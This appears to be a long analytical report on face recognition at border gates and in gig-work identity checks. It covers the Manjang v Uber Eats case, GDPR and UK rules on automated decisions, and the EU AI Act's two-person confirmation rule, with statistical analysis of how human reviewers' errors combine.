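The share of impostors admitted can never be lower than *h*, the share an officer's face check accepts. If an officer accepts 14% of impostors, about 14% will get through however good the gate is. The gate helps honest travellers by reducing the number whom an officer wrongly doubts from 6,000 to 300 or fewer, and the number an officer must see by at least 95%.

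Officers could avoid much of this loss by treating a rejection as evidence that the traveller may be an impostor. At the 2015 limits, an impostor is about 20 times as likely as an honest traveller to fail at the gate. About one in 500 of the people the gate sends to an officer is therefore an impostor, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole queue. At the Entry/Exit System's limits, the share is about one in 100. That justifies checking a second document or asking a few questions, though nearly all referred travellers are still honest.

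Officers may also do worse on these referrals than the 14% suggests. When a simulated gate labelled pairs "unresolved", participants in three experiments by Fysh and Bindemann were right on 74% to 88% of same-person pairs but only 40% to 69% of different-person pairs. At those rates, they would accept three to six of the ten impostors. The participants were not working officers and had only photographs to go on, so officers at a real gate might perform differently.

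Choosing better officers would therefore improve security more than choosing a better gate. In this example, reducing the gate's false match rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would keep out an extra 0.004 impostors, while reducing the officer's rate from 14% to 5% would keep out about 0.9. White and colleagues recommend selecting staff for their ability to match faces. Gates make this easier because an agency needs only enough skilled people to handle the referrals.

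### Errors that an onlooker would notice

A gate and an officer can fail on different faces, which average error rates don't show. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial face recognition networks in 2019. On four difficult matching tests, people averaged around 70% correct, while the best network made six errors in 700 pairs, one of them because it failed to find a face.

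The researchers then altered photographs to make women look like men and men look like women. They also altered faces, most of them white, to look Black. They tested whether each network would still match an altered face with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person.

| Change to the face | Best network on the ordinary tests | Range across all six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | 100% matched | 43–100% |
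| Woman to man | 99% | 30–99% |
| Man, white to Black | 76% | 0.5–76% |
| Woman, white to Black | 44% | 0–45% |

The networks that recognised people best on ordinary tests generally matched altered faces most often. Networks learn to ignore changes in light, make-up and age, and the better ones apparently also learn to ignore changes that would make a person reject the match at once.

This is weaker evidence of a security problem than it sounds. Every altered image came from a photograph of the right person, so Hancock and colleagues note that "match" is not necessarily the wrong answer. The experiment shows that a network can be highly accurate on normal photographs and still accept an image that any onlooker would reject, but it doesn't measure how often a network confuses a real man with a real woman.

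A gate could refuse any match in which the two faces appear to differ in sex or race. Hancock and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it to public debate. Such a rule could stop many honest travellers. The only network the researchers used to classify faces labelled 8 of 132 women (6%) in unaltered photographs as men. That error rate is higher than the share of honest travellers that Frontex allows a gate to reject for all reasons combined. Showing the two photographs to an officer would be gentler than refusing the match, but the officer would have to look before the gate opened.

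### Identical twins

Twins cause the opposite difficulty, because two different people have almost the same face. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms for NIST on photographs of 698 pairs of twins. They used a threshold that gave one false match in 10,000 comparisons between unrelated people of the same sex. These are the results for five of the most accurate algorithms on photographs taken at festivals for twins.

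| Pair of twins | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Identical | 99.5–99.6% |
| Non-identical, same sex | 78–85% |
| Non-identical, different sex | 3–16% |

A person who borrowed an identical twin's passport would almost certainly get through a gate that used such software. Better algorithms did not help. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that a threshold high enough to separate twins would reject too many honest people to be practical.

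An officer may be no better than a gate at telling identical twins apart. In a 2023 experiment by Parde and colleagues, a face recognition network was more accurate than people at this task. A gate using such a network could still accept nearly all pairs of twins as matches, because the network can give most same-person pairs a slightly higher score than pairs of twins and still score both above the gate's threshold.

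NIST's team suggests using sharper photographs that show pores and skin texture, which many current networks lose by shrinking the image. Fingerprints are another solution, because even identical twins have different ones, and EU passports already store two. The problem is also limited in scale, because the impostor needs a twin with a suitable passport. If police discover the fraud, they can easily trace a twin who knowingly lent the passport.

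### Blended and artificial faces

A "morph" is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If one of them obtains a genuine passport with that photograph, both may be able to use it. The chip is authentic and the printed photograph matches the stored one, so the passport passes the gate's document checks.

A simplified calculation shows why the face comparison may also accept the blend. Suppose two strangers' templates are at right angles, giving a cosine of 0, and the blend's template lies halfway between them. The blend is then 45 degrees from each person, with a cosine of 0.71. If two ordinary pictures of the same person score about 0.7 and pictures of strangers score near 0, a threshold low enough to allow for ageing and bad light may accept the blend for both people. A stricter threshold would stop more blends but also more rightful holders. Real templates won't fall exactly halfway,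 so the numbers are only illustrative.

An officer faces the same difficulty, since the photograph resembles the person at the desk. The Sydney officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else entirely. They probably would not catch most blended photographs that were partly of the traveller, unless the blending had left visible flaws.

The passport office is the best place to stop blended face photographs, because staff there can take the photograph themselves instead of accepting one from the applicant. CEN's *Personal identification* (2025), a guide from the European standards body, covers blended faces at the point of recognition but excludes the taking of photographs for new passports. A gate that complies with the guide can therefore still receive a blended photograph from a genuine passport chip.

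An impostor may also wear a disguise or mask, present a picture or an artificial face to the camera, or feed false image data into the system. Wholly artificial images are harder to use at an airport gate than in an app on the customer's own phone, because the traveller has to stand in front of a government camera, often within sight of staff. A mask might pass a forward-facing camera but look odd to an officer standing to one side.

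Frontex recommends that a gate include some means of detecting fakes. It gives exact limits for ordinary errors but no required detection rate for fakes. The 0.1% limit is therefore a poor guide to how a gate will respond to a blended face, a mask or an artificial face. An agency needs to test its software and its officers on the same examples of each to know which is better at catching them.

### One flaw at every gate

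Gates that use the same software and threshold make largely the same mistakes, so an impostor who fools one can expect to fool the others. Officers make different mistakes from one another even when their average accuracy is the same, and an impostor can't know which officer will be on duty.

The same repetition affects honest people. If false non-matches occur randomly at a rate of 5%, someone who crosses the border 20 times a year will see an officer about once. If they always affect the same people, one traveller in 20 will fail on every trip and the others never will. The overall rate is 5% in both cases, so an agency also has to look at how often individuals or groups fail.

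A faulty update could raise the error rate at every gate overnight. Frontex suggests checking error rates continuously or at least periodically, for example once a year, but a yearly check could leave a fault undetected for months. Monthly measurement, as in the Entry/Exit System, should reveal a general rise in false matches much sooner, but it is unlikely to reveal a new weakness to masks or blends because the test compares ordinary travellers with one another.

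Buying a second product is only a partial remedy. Hancock and colleagues used rank correlations to measure how closely their six networks and the human participants agreed about which pairs were difficult.

| Judges compared | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One network with another | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| A network with people | 0.41 | 0.27 |

A second network would therefore probably repeat more of the first one's errors than a person would, although the person would also add many new ones. With centralised software, an agency can correct every gate at once after it finds a fault. Retraining thousands of officers takes far longer, and the Sydney results suggest it may not work.

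### What an officer can do besides compare faces

White and colleagues deliberately removed behavioural clues. Their applicants did not know whether the photograph on the officer's screen was the right one, so they had no reason to act nervously. A real impostor does know, and may struggle to answer questions about the passport owner's life or journey. The 14% error rate doesn't account for the help these clues could give an officer. Nervousness alone is poor evidence, since many honest travellers are anxious at a border, but an answer that contradicts the passport or a travel record gives the officer something to check besides the face.

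A passport reader can verify a chip's digital signature, which nobody can do by eye. It has more trouble comparing the printed photograph with the one stored on the chip, because security patterns on the page interfere. Frontex estimates that software would fail to match about 10% of genuine printed photographs. It therefore treats a mismatch as a reason for an officer to examine the page more closely for signs of tampering.

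Some people cannot use a gate at all, even when its matching software makes no errors. Frontex requires cameras to work at least for travellers from 140 to 200 centimetres tall, so a gate that only just complies may miss a child or a very short adult. CEN also mentions wheelchair users, people with impaired sight, and people who have difficulty showing their whole face for cultural reasons. Its guide calls for an alternative, such as an identity check on separate equipment with help from a member of staff.

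## The Uber Eats courier and the right to a human decision

Uber Eats closed the account of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, on 30 April 2021 and told him that his photographs did not match his face. Unlike a traveller whom a passport gate fails to recognise, he had no one he could go to in person. Manjang, who is black and of African descent, blamed racially biased software. Uber later said that its software had recognised him every time and that human reviewers had made the mistake.

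### Forty-three selfies

Couriers can't work or earn without the Uber Eats app. From time to time it asks for a selfie, which Uber compares with the courier's profile picture. A preliminary judgment, the Employment Tribunals' *Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022), summarises the process as Uber described it:

- The courier chooses whether software or people compare the two pictures. The software came from Microsoft.
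- If he chooses people, three specialists look at the pictures, and he fails if at least two of them see no match.
- If he chooses the software and it rejects him, three human reviewers check the result.
- After a first failure, Uber asks whether a substitute was using the account. At the time, a second failure at any later date closed the account, subject to appeal.

Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. According to Uber, he chose the software for 36 and passed them all. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and failed one, on 1 December 2020. Uber asked him to register a substitute, which would have reset the count. He did not, and the failure stayed on his record. The process therefore gave a remedy to a courier who had let somebody else work, but not to one whom the reviewers had failed to recognise.

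The failure mattered five months later because of an automatic rule that Uber calls "McFly". A second judgment, the Employment Tribunals' *Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023), describes the rule, which closes an account that has four suspicious log-ins and a past failed face check. A log-in is suspicious if a change of device, together with the time and place, suggests that more than one person is using the account. Uber's systems recorded four such log-ins on Manjang's account on 28 and 29 April, and the rule closed it the next day.

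### What Uber told him

Nobody told Manjang about the rule. At 9.13pm Uber emailed him, accusing him of sharing his account "on multiple occasions". Shortly before midnight it sent another message saying he had failed a face check. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist, and the next morning he asked for a person to look at his photographs. Uber cited "continued mismatches". An agent called Ken then assured him that the company would never discriminate, but said that nobody would phone him and that the decision stood.

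Uber later accepted that Manjang had received the wrong reasons. His complaint should have gone to a team that reviews closed accounts, but two levels of support staff, who couldn't see the records of his face checks, handled it and never passed it on. Uber attributed this to human error. It could not establish what review, if any, Ken had meant when he said the company had reviewed the account.

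Uber restored the account on 16 September, after 139 days. For privacy reasons, its reviewers could no longer view the December selfie, so they could not confirm the failure and gave Manjang the benefit of the doubt. When staff later recovered the picture, they found it was dark but probably showed him. Nobody told him that he could work again, although Uber says he went online about half an hour after the account was restored.

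In BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the company describes its system as including "robust human review". People had reviewed the December selfie but got it wrong. Nobody reviewed the decision to close the account before it took effect, and the staff who answered Manjang afterwards did not have the evidence.

### What the settlement left undecided

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded Manjang's claim. The claim included indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. Uber asked the judge, A. Frazer, to dismiss the case without a full hearing. Frazer refused in 2022 and again in 2023, finding that the decision to close the account was automated and that face recognition's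 role in it remained unclear.

A 17-day hearing was due in November 2024, but the parties settled in March of that year for an undisclosed sum. According to slides from the regulator, EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, Uber did not admit liability. No tribunal ever decided:

- whether the software was racially biased;
- whether it had ever rejected Manjang. His lawyers argued that Uber's log left out failed attempts. Uber replied that these were unclear pictures that never became checks and could not count against him;
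- whether the human reviewers' mistake had anything to do with race. His lawyers added this claim after Uber put the blame on people;
- whether staff refused to phone him because he had complained of racism;
- whether Uber could justify its checks.

*Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) therefore goes too far in stating that "ethnically-biased" software led to the suspension. But Uber's log is only weak evidence that people were worse than the software at recognising him, because if the single failure had been equally likely to fall on any of the 43 checks, it would have fallen among the seven human ones 16% of the time.

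### How a small failure rate adds up

Errors build up over repeated checks just as they do over comparisons with a large gallery. If the checks are independent and each has a probability *p* of wrongly rejecting the right person, the chance of at least one such false non-match in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Manjang's lawyers asked Uber for its pass rates, but neither judgment gives them, so the rates below are assumptions. The table covers his 43 checks and the 250 a courier would take in a year at about one per working day.

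| Assumed failure rate per check | At least one failure in 43 | At least two in 43 | At least one in 250 | At least two in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% | 22% | 3% |
| 1% | 35% | 7% | 92% | 71% |

If a check is right 99% of the time, most honest couriers who take it daily would fail it twice within a year, which was enough to close an account under Uber's old rule. Failures never expired, so they kept adding up. If they had expired after three months, Manjang's December failure would not have counted against him in April.

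In practice, failures are correlated, and they affect some people more than others. A courier with an old profile picture or a poor phone camera may fail repeatedly, and error rates can differ by ethnicity. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* describes American delivery workers who say they lost their accounts because face recognition failed to recognize them after they changed their appearance.

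A panel of three people reduces these errors only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently rejects 10% of genuine selfies, at least two will reject the same one 2.8% of the time. If all three are misled by the same selfies, such as dark ones, the figure stays at 10%. Choosing people over software could also increase a courier's risk of being wrongly rejected. Under Uber's process, a courier who chose the software failed only if both it and the panel rejected him. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of genuine selfies and the panel 2.8%, and their errors were unrelated, he would fail about 0.03% of checks, a hundredth of the rate for a courier who went straight to the panel.

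A courier whom the system rejects loses income and has to disprove an accusation. A passport could have proved who Manjang was, but not that nobody else had used his account. The December selfie was the best evidence in his favour, and only Uber could retrieve it.

### Why companies check faces

Uber has good reasons to check who is using an account. Someone who borrows or rents one may have avoided the company's background checks or may not be allowed to work in the UK, and customers give couriers their addresses. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* reports that Uber introduced the check partly to meet UK licensing requirements. An automatic rule can act while a stranger is still using the account.

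Combining log-ins with a face check is also sensible in principle, because each can make up for the other's weakness. A courier's log-in may look suspicious because he has a new phone, but he should still pass a face check. How much the combination adds depends on how many honest couriers already have a failure on record.

Suppose the log-ins alone indicate a 50% chance that an account is shared, and 60% of shared accounts have a failed check. If the check wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine selfies, about 4% of honest couriers will fail at least once in 43 checks, and about 7% of the accounts closed under the rule will belong to honest couriers. If it wrongly rejects 1%, about 35% of honest couriers will fail at least once, and about 37% of the closed accounts will be theirs. These figures are invented, and neither judgment shows how often the real rule was right. Still, the example suggests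 that a company should know its false non-match rate before it treats an old failure as evidence of fraud.

### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It is worded as a right, but the Amsterdam legal researcher Metikoš (2023) describes it as a prohibition, so people need not object before it protects them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Fully automated decisions based on biometric data used to identify someone are allowed only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

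Much depends on the word "solely". Law lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University site, quote EU guidance that a decision is not solely automated if a person assesses the machine's result and considers other factors before deciding. Uber argued that its McFly rule was not fully automated, because people had either checked the failed selfie or been available to do so. That argument is poor by the guidance's standard, because the December reviewers compared two pictures and could not have considered log-ins that happened the following April. Frazer did not rule on the point, because the case concerned discrimination rather than data protection.

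Courts in Amsterdam decided a similar question about Uber ride drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team investigated each alert and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The appeal court reversed that finding in April 2023. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's conclusion that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports instead that people were meaningfully involved in every case. That matches the district court's ruling, and three other summaries agree that the appeal court rejected it.

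The appeal court also found that Uber had wrongly refused to explain the decisions to three of the four drivers, and that trade secrets did not justify the refusal. Uber did not fully comply with the order to explain. In October 2023 a court imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

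In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers that did not involve face checks. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed some accounts over ratings, with no human involvement. Uber is appealing. It says, in a Reuters report carried by Euronext, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent closures, and that it closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021. But the regulator treated even a temporary suspension as significant, because drivers can't earn during it. Uber also described Manjang's 139 days without access as temporary.

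EU countries have until December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Under the directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and a worker who asks for a review has a right to a reply within two weeks.

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules for most kinds of data. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A company may now automate a significant decision on almost any lawful ground, provided it informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Automated decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, are still generally banned. They are allowed only if the person gives explicit consent, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public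 interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

A rule like McFly might fall under either part of the Act. A face template that software uses to confirm identity is biometric data, but a photograph that a person looks at generally isn't. The stricter rules would probably apply today if software had failed Manjang in December, because closing his account would have relied partly on biometric data. The looser rules might apply if people had failed him, as Uber says.

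Under the new British rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Amsterdam rulings and Manjang's case help show what such involvement should require.

### What makes a review meaningful

BDK Advokati, a law firm commenting on the Amsterdam rulings, concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a support agent who can only repeat it does not qualify. The reviewer also needs the evidence, which in Manjang's case meant the selfie, the profile picture, the log-in records and the rule that connected them. Deleting selfies quickly protects couriers' privacy, but a company that counts a failed check against someone should keep the picture for as long as it does so.

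These conditions don't guarantee a correct answer. The December panel had the power to pass Manjang and could see both pictures, yet at least two of its three members probably failed to recognise him. A reviewer also needs time, mainly to look for other evidence. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, letting people look at a pair of faces for ten seconds instead of two made their final answers only slightly more accurate. The courier needs a quick answer too, because even a careful review can cost him months of income if it comes as late as Manjang's did.

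A hearing can give the reviewer evidence the machine never had. In December, instead of asking Manjang to register a substitute, Uber could have invited him to show that the selfie was his, for example by taking another in better light. That might have removed the failure from his record within minutes, and without that failure the four suspicious log-ins would not have triggered the rule. A new selfie can't settle every case, since an account's owner could take one and then hand the phone back to somebody else. In April a reviewer would also have needed to ask Manjang about the log-ins and check whether he had changed phones and where he had been working.

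## The European rule that two people must confirm an identification

In the Uber drivers' cases, the Amsterdam courts had to decide whether anyone had really reviewed the company's decisions. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, has a more mechanical rule for one type of face recognition. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people have confirmed it.

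### What the two people have to confirm

The European Commission's *Article 14* currently bars a "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system, from taking any "action or decision" based on an identification unless two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. "Action" probably covers a guard walking up to a customer as well as an arrest. The rule applies only when the system identifies somebody, so the two people can stop false matches but not false non-matches, such as when the system misses a banned customer.

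A lot depends on the word "separately", which the article doesn't define. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces recital 73 of the Act's explanatory preamble, which allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, it may be enough for the system's logs to record two separate verifications. The article doesn't stop the second person from knowing the first one's answer, or either of them from seeing the machine's. The FBI examiner who verified Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint already knew his colleague's conclusion and might well have met this standard.

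The two people also only have to confirm who somebody is. They don't have to find other evidence or decide whether the planned action is justified. Two careful reviewers could have correctly confirmed that the dating profile in Jacksonville showed Nick's face, and police could still have arrested the wrong man.

Under Article 14(4), the provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it in a way that enables reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on its output. Reviewers must also be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its answer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose competent, trained reviewers and support them.

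Awareness is a weak remedy. Even when Fysh and Bindemann told students to ignore the labels on pairs of faces, the labels affected their answers. The article also mentions only over-reliance, but in most experiments with an accurate machine, reviewers did more damage by overruling its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones.

### Why a stadium entrance can fall outside the rule

The two-person rule covers "remote biometric identification systems". The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a reference database. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses, shows that the category excludes one-to-one verification systems, whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Lawmakers left these systems out because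 they considered them likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights compared with systems that can scan crowds without their participation.

That fairly describes a phone or a passport gate, but it fits Manjang's case less well, because he lost access to his work for 139 days after a check of this kind. Software that manages workers can be high-risk under a different heading of the Act, in which case the general duties of Article 14 would apply but the two-person rule would not.

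Draft guidelines from May 2026 show where the European Commission would set the rule's limits. They are not strictly binding (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*), but regulators are likely to follow them.

| Commission's example | Comparison | Remote identification? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a burglar seen on a private security camera | One-to-many | Yes |
| Searching stadium footage for offenders after an incident | One-to-many | Yes |
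| Checking for banned fans as people step up to a camera at the entrance | One-to-many | No |
| Admitting registered visitors through a "smart corridor" | One-to-many | No |
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank | One-to-one | No |
| Comparing a driver's fingerprint with the one on their identity card | One-to-one | No |

The third and fourth examples are identification searches, but the Commission leaves them out because the people take an active part. The exclusion is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. With the same gallery, threshold and image quality, a fan who resembles a banned hooligan is just as likely to set off a false match at the entrance as under a camera in the roof. At the entrance, though, he is in front of staff and can show them identification. A supermarket that scans shoppers as they walk past would probably come under the rule, but a chain might avoid it by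 making customers stop at a camera by the door.

### The exception for police and borders

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person rule only where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". The article doesn't limit the exemption to emergencies, so legislators could exempt routine searches too. A detective might then need fewer confirmations to make an arrest than the two that shop staff would need to ask a customer to leave.

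The exception is easiest to justify when an officer gets an alert about a violent suspect and has no trained colleague nearby. Such cases should be fairly rare, because the operator can count as one of the two people and the other can work elsewhere.

For police searches made after the event, Article 26(10) also prohibits any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and is based solely on the system's output. The European Commission's *Recital 35* contains a parallel rule for live police use. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a detective who compares the two faces again, or shows the suspect's picture to a witness, could argue that the decision no longer rests on the software alone. Yet a lookalike can mislead the detective and the witness as well as the software. Detroit's settlement closes this gap for line-ups.

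Police must also get authorisation for a targeted search for a suspected or convicted person, either in advance or within 48 hours. It must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions the courts can review. Police don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on "objective and verifiable facts directly ...". Footage of a burglary would probably qualify, so a search like the one that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest would need no authorisation under this article. The article doesn't require a judge who authorises the use of the system to check whether a match is right.

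The record-keeping duties may do more to expose errors than the two-person rule. Police must document every use of an identification system in the case file and report their use to regulators each year. American police publish no such national reports.

### A later start

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for high-risk systems in this category. That date applies whether or not technical standards are ready. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

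Many systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market by that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A shop that installs cameras in 2027 could therefore keep acting on one employee's judgement for years. The guidelines may also change before the Commission adopts the final version, which it planned to do by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide.

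### What the second reviewer adds

In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If two reviewers each accept false matches at that rate, both will accept about 4% of them if their errors are independent, and nearly 21% if both mistake the same lookalikes for matches.

The cases in between follow from a short formula. Let *a* be the share of false matches that each reviewer accepts, *r* the share of true matches that each rejects, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

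false matches that both accept = *a* − (1 − *ρ*) × *a*(1 − *a*)

true matches that at least one rejects = *r* + (1 − *ρ*) × *r*(1 − *r*)

The table uses 21% for *a* and 33% for *r*, the share of the hardest true matches that the same volunteers rejected.

| Correlation between errors | False matches accepted | Hard true matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 44% |
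| 1 | 21% | 33% |

Two fully independent reviewers would stop nearly all the false matches, but they would also reject more than half of the difficult true ones, because a match fails if either reviewer refuses to confirm it.

Keeping the reviewers in separate rooms doesn't make their errors independent. In an invented example, a fifth of false matches are such close lookalikes that any reviewer has an 80% chance of accepting them, and the chance is about 6% for the rest. Each reviewer then accepts 21% of false matches overall. Two reviewers would both accept about 4% if their errors were independent, but in this example they both accept 13%. Requiring a third confirmation only reduces that to 10%. I expect real searches to look more like this example than like the independent case, since a search selects for resemblance.

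The value of a second reviewer depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it issues 1,000 alerts and each reviewer rejects 5% of ordinary true matches. If 100 of the alerts are false and the reviewers' errors are independent, adding the second reviewer prevents about 17 wrongful actions and loses 43 correct matches. If 500 are false, it prevents 83 and loses 24. Both effects are smaller if the reviewers' errors are correlated. A supermarket might reasonably reject the trade-off in the first case, but for arrests even that looks acceptable, because police can look for more evidence against a suspect they missed but can't undo a wrongful overnight detention.

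Article 14(5) doesn't settle what happens when the reviewers disagree. "At least two" could be read as letting a deployer ask another person after one refuses to confirm a match. If reviewers' errors are independent, 11% of false matches would get two confirmations from a panel of three, and 28% would from a panel of five. The panel of five would therefore do worse than a single reviewer. A deployer should treat the first refusal as final, or at least fix the size of the panel in advance.

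### Reasons for review that don't depend on accuracy

There might be reasons to involve people even if a second reviewer caught no errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, criticises rules that require a human role, but he cites several writers who defend having one.

One reason for the rule is that a person can answer for the decision by explaining it to a court, apologising or resigning. Article 14(5) serves this aim by requiring reviewers with authority, whose confirmations can be logged. But a company or police force can be answerable without a reviewer, since it chose the software and the threshold. Requiring two people may even weaken responsibility if each assumes that the other checked properly.

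Danielle Citron's work on due process, which Green cites, concerns a person's chance to learn the case against them and reply. A suspect has no way to rebut a similarity score, but can check a reviewer's reason, such as "the scar is missing", against the photographs. Reviewers do not always give their real reasons, though, as when the FBI's examiners explained away the differences in Mayfield's print. An appeal after the decision can also meet much of the need for a chance to reply, so due process supports review beforehand mainly where the harm is immediate, as with an arrest.

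I find discretion the most persuasive of these arguments, because it would hold even if the software were perfect. Michael Lipsky and Bernardo Zacka, whom Green cites, studied how front-line officials use judgement when applying general rules to particular people. Reuben Binns connects human judgement with individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. For example, a pharmacy's system may correctly recognise a banned shoplifter who has come to collect her child's medicine, and somebody still has to decide whether to serve her. Discretion can also allow prejudice to influence decisions. Article 14 allows reviewers to disregard the system's output in a particular case, but the two confirmations concern only identity.

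Green also cites Meg Leta Jones and Ben Wagner on human dignity. On this view, letting a machine settle something important about a person is disrespectful, however accurate the machine is. The argument is stronger for a hearing than for the review in Article 14(5), where two strangers may look at a picture for a few seconds and never meet the person in it. Some travellers may find an automatic gate less demeaning than a suspicious officer. Aziz Huq, another of Green's sources, doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision.

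### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. His first objection is that people do this badly, deferring to wrong answers and overruling right ones. He later told the Financial Times that reviewers also have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

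Green's other objections would matter even if reviewers were fairly good. An oversight rule makes a faulty or controversial system look safe, so an agency can adopt the system without fixing it. When the system harms somebody, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green points to Detroit, where blame for a face recognition failure shifted to the people using the technology.

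Two later cases fit this argument well. The Home Office answered evidence of racial bias in the police photo search by pointing to the human checks, and the evaluators of the New Zealand supermarket trial blamed the human process for all nine wrongful approaches. Both would have found the software's errors harder to defend without a human check.

The first objection is weaker for faces than for many of the systems Green had in mind. The question of whether two photographs show the same person has a right answer, and untrained volunteers rejected most of the false matches in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. Abolishing the two-person rule wouldn't improve the algorithms, and a shop could then act on every alert. The Act also presents oversight as a defence against risks that remain after its other requirements are met, so a provider shouldn't be able to use two reviewers to excuse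 poor software. It is unclear whether regulators will enforce this.

### Testing the reviewers before relying on them

Under Green's alternative, before buying an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision, taking into account how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency would also need empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

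*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. The choice of test matters for Article 14(5) because a system could pass a checklist when two trained people had clicked "confirm" and the log had recorded both clicks, even if neither person had looked at the faces.

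A deployer could test a pair of reviewers by planting known false matches among the real alerts and counting how many both reviewers confirm. If they confirm none of 75, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the pair's true rate of confirming such matches is below 4%. The planted faces must be strangers whom the system scores highly, because random strangers would be too easy to reject. The test also needs planted true matches, because otherwise a pair could pass by rejecting everything. A single New Zealand supermarket, with an alert about every three days, would struggle to run this test, but a chain could run it across all its stores.

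### Other evidence, or review of uncertain cases only

Requiring independent corroboration avoids shared errors. In the lookalike example above, 13% of false matches got past two reviewers. If other evidence, such as location records, wrongly implicated an innocent suspect one time in 20, about 0.7% would get past both steps, compared with 10% if a third reviewer checked the faces instead. The one in 20 is a guess, but even a much higher error rate would let through fewer false matches than a third reviewer would. Detectives can usually look for such evidence before an arrest, but a shop assistant with an unnamed picture and a customer at the till often can't.

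Another proposal is to let the machine decide the clear cases and send people only the uncertain ones, whose scores are near the threshold. This gives reviewers more time for each case and fewer chances to overrule a right answer. In the 2024 experiment by Carragher and colleagues, people overruled about 7% of the machine's right answers and 56% of its wrong ones. At those rates, and counting all errors equally, review reduces errors only if more than one in nine of the referred decisions is wrong. The table applies the rates to an imaginary system that makes 10,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong.

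| Decisions reviewed | Machine errors among them | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 10,000 | 50 | 28 | 681 | 703 |
| The 500 least certain | 43 | 24 | 31 | 57 |
| The 200 least certain | 40 | 22 | 11 | 39 |

Human review helps only when the narrowest selection of cases is sent to reviewers, and the actual gain could be smaller than estimated because people also find many of the uncertain cases hard. Reviewers also never see the machine's high-confidence errors. An identical twin or a blended passport photograph can score well above the threshold, so an agency would need another defence against such cases.

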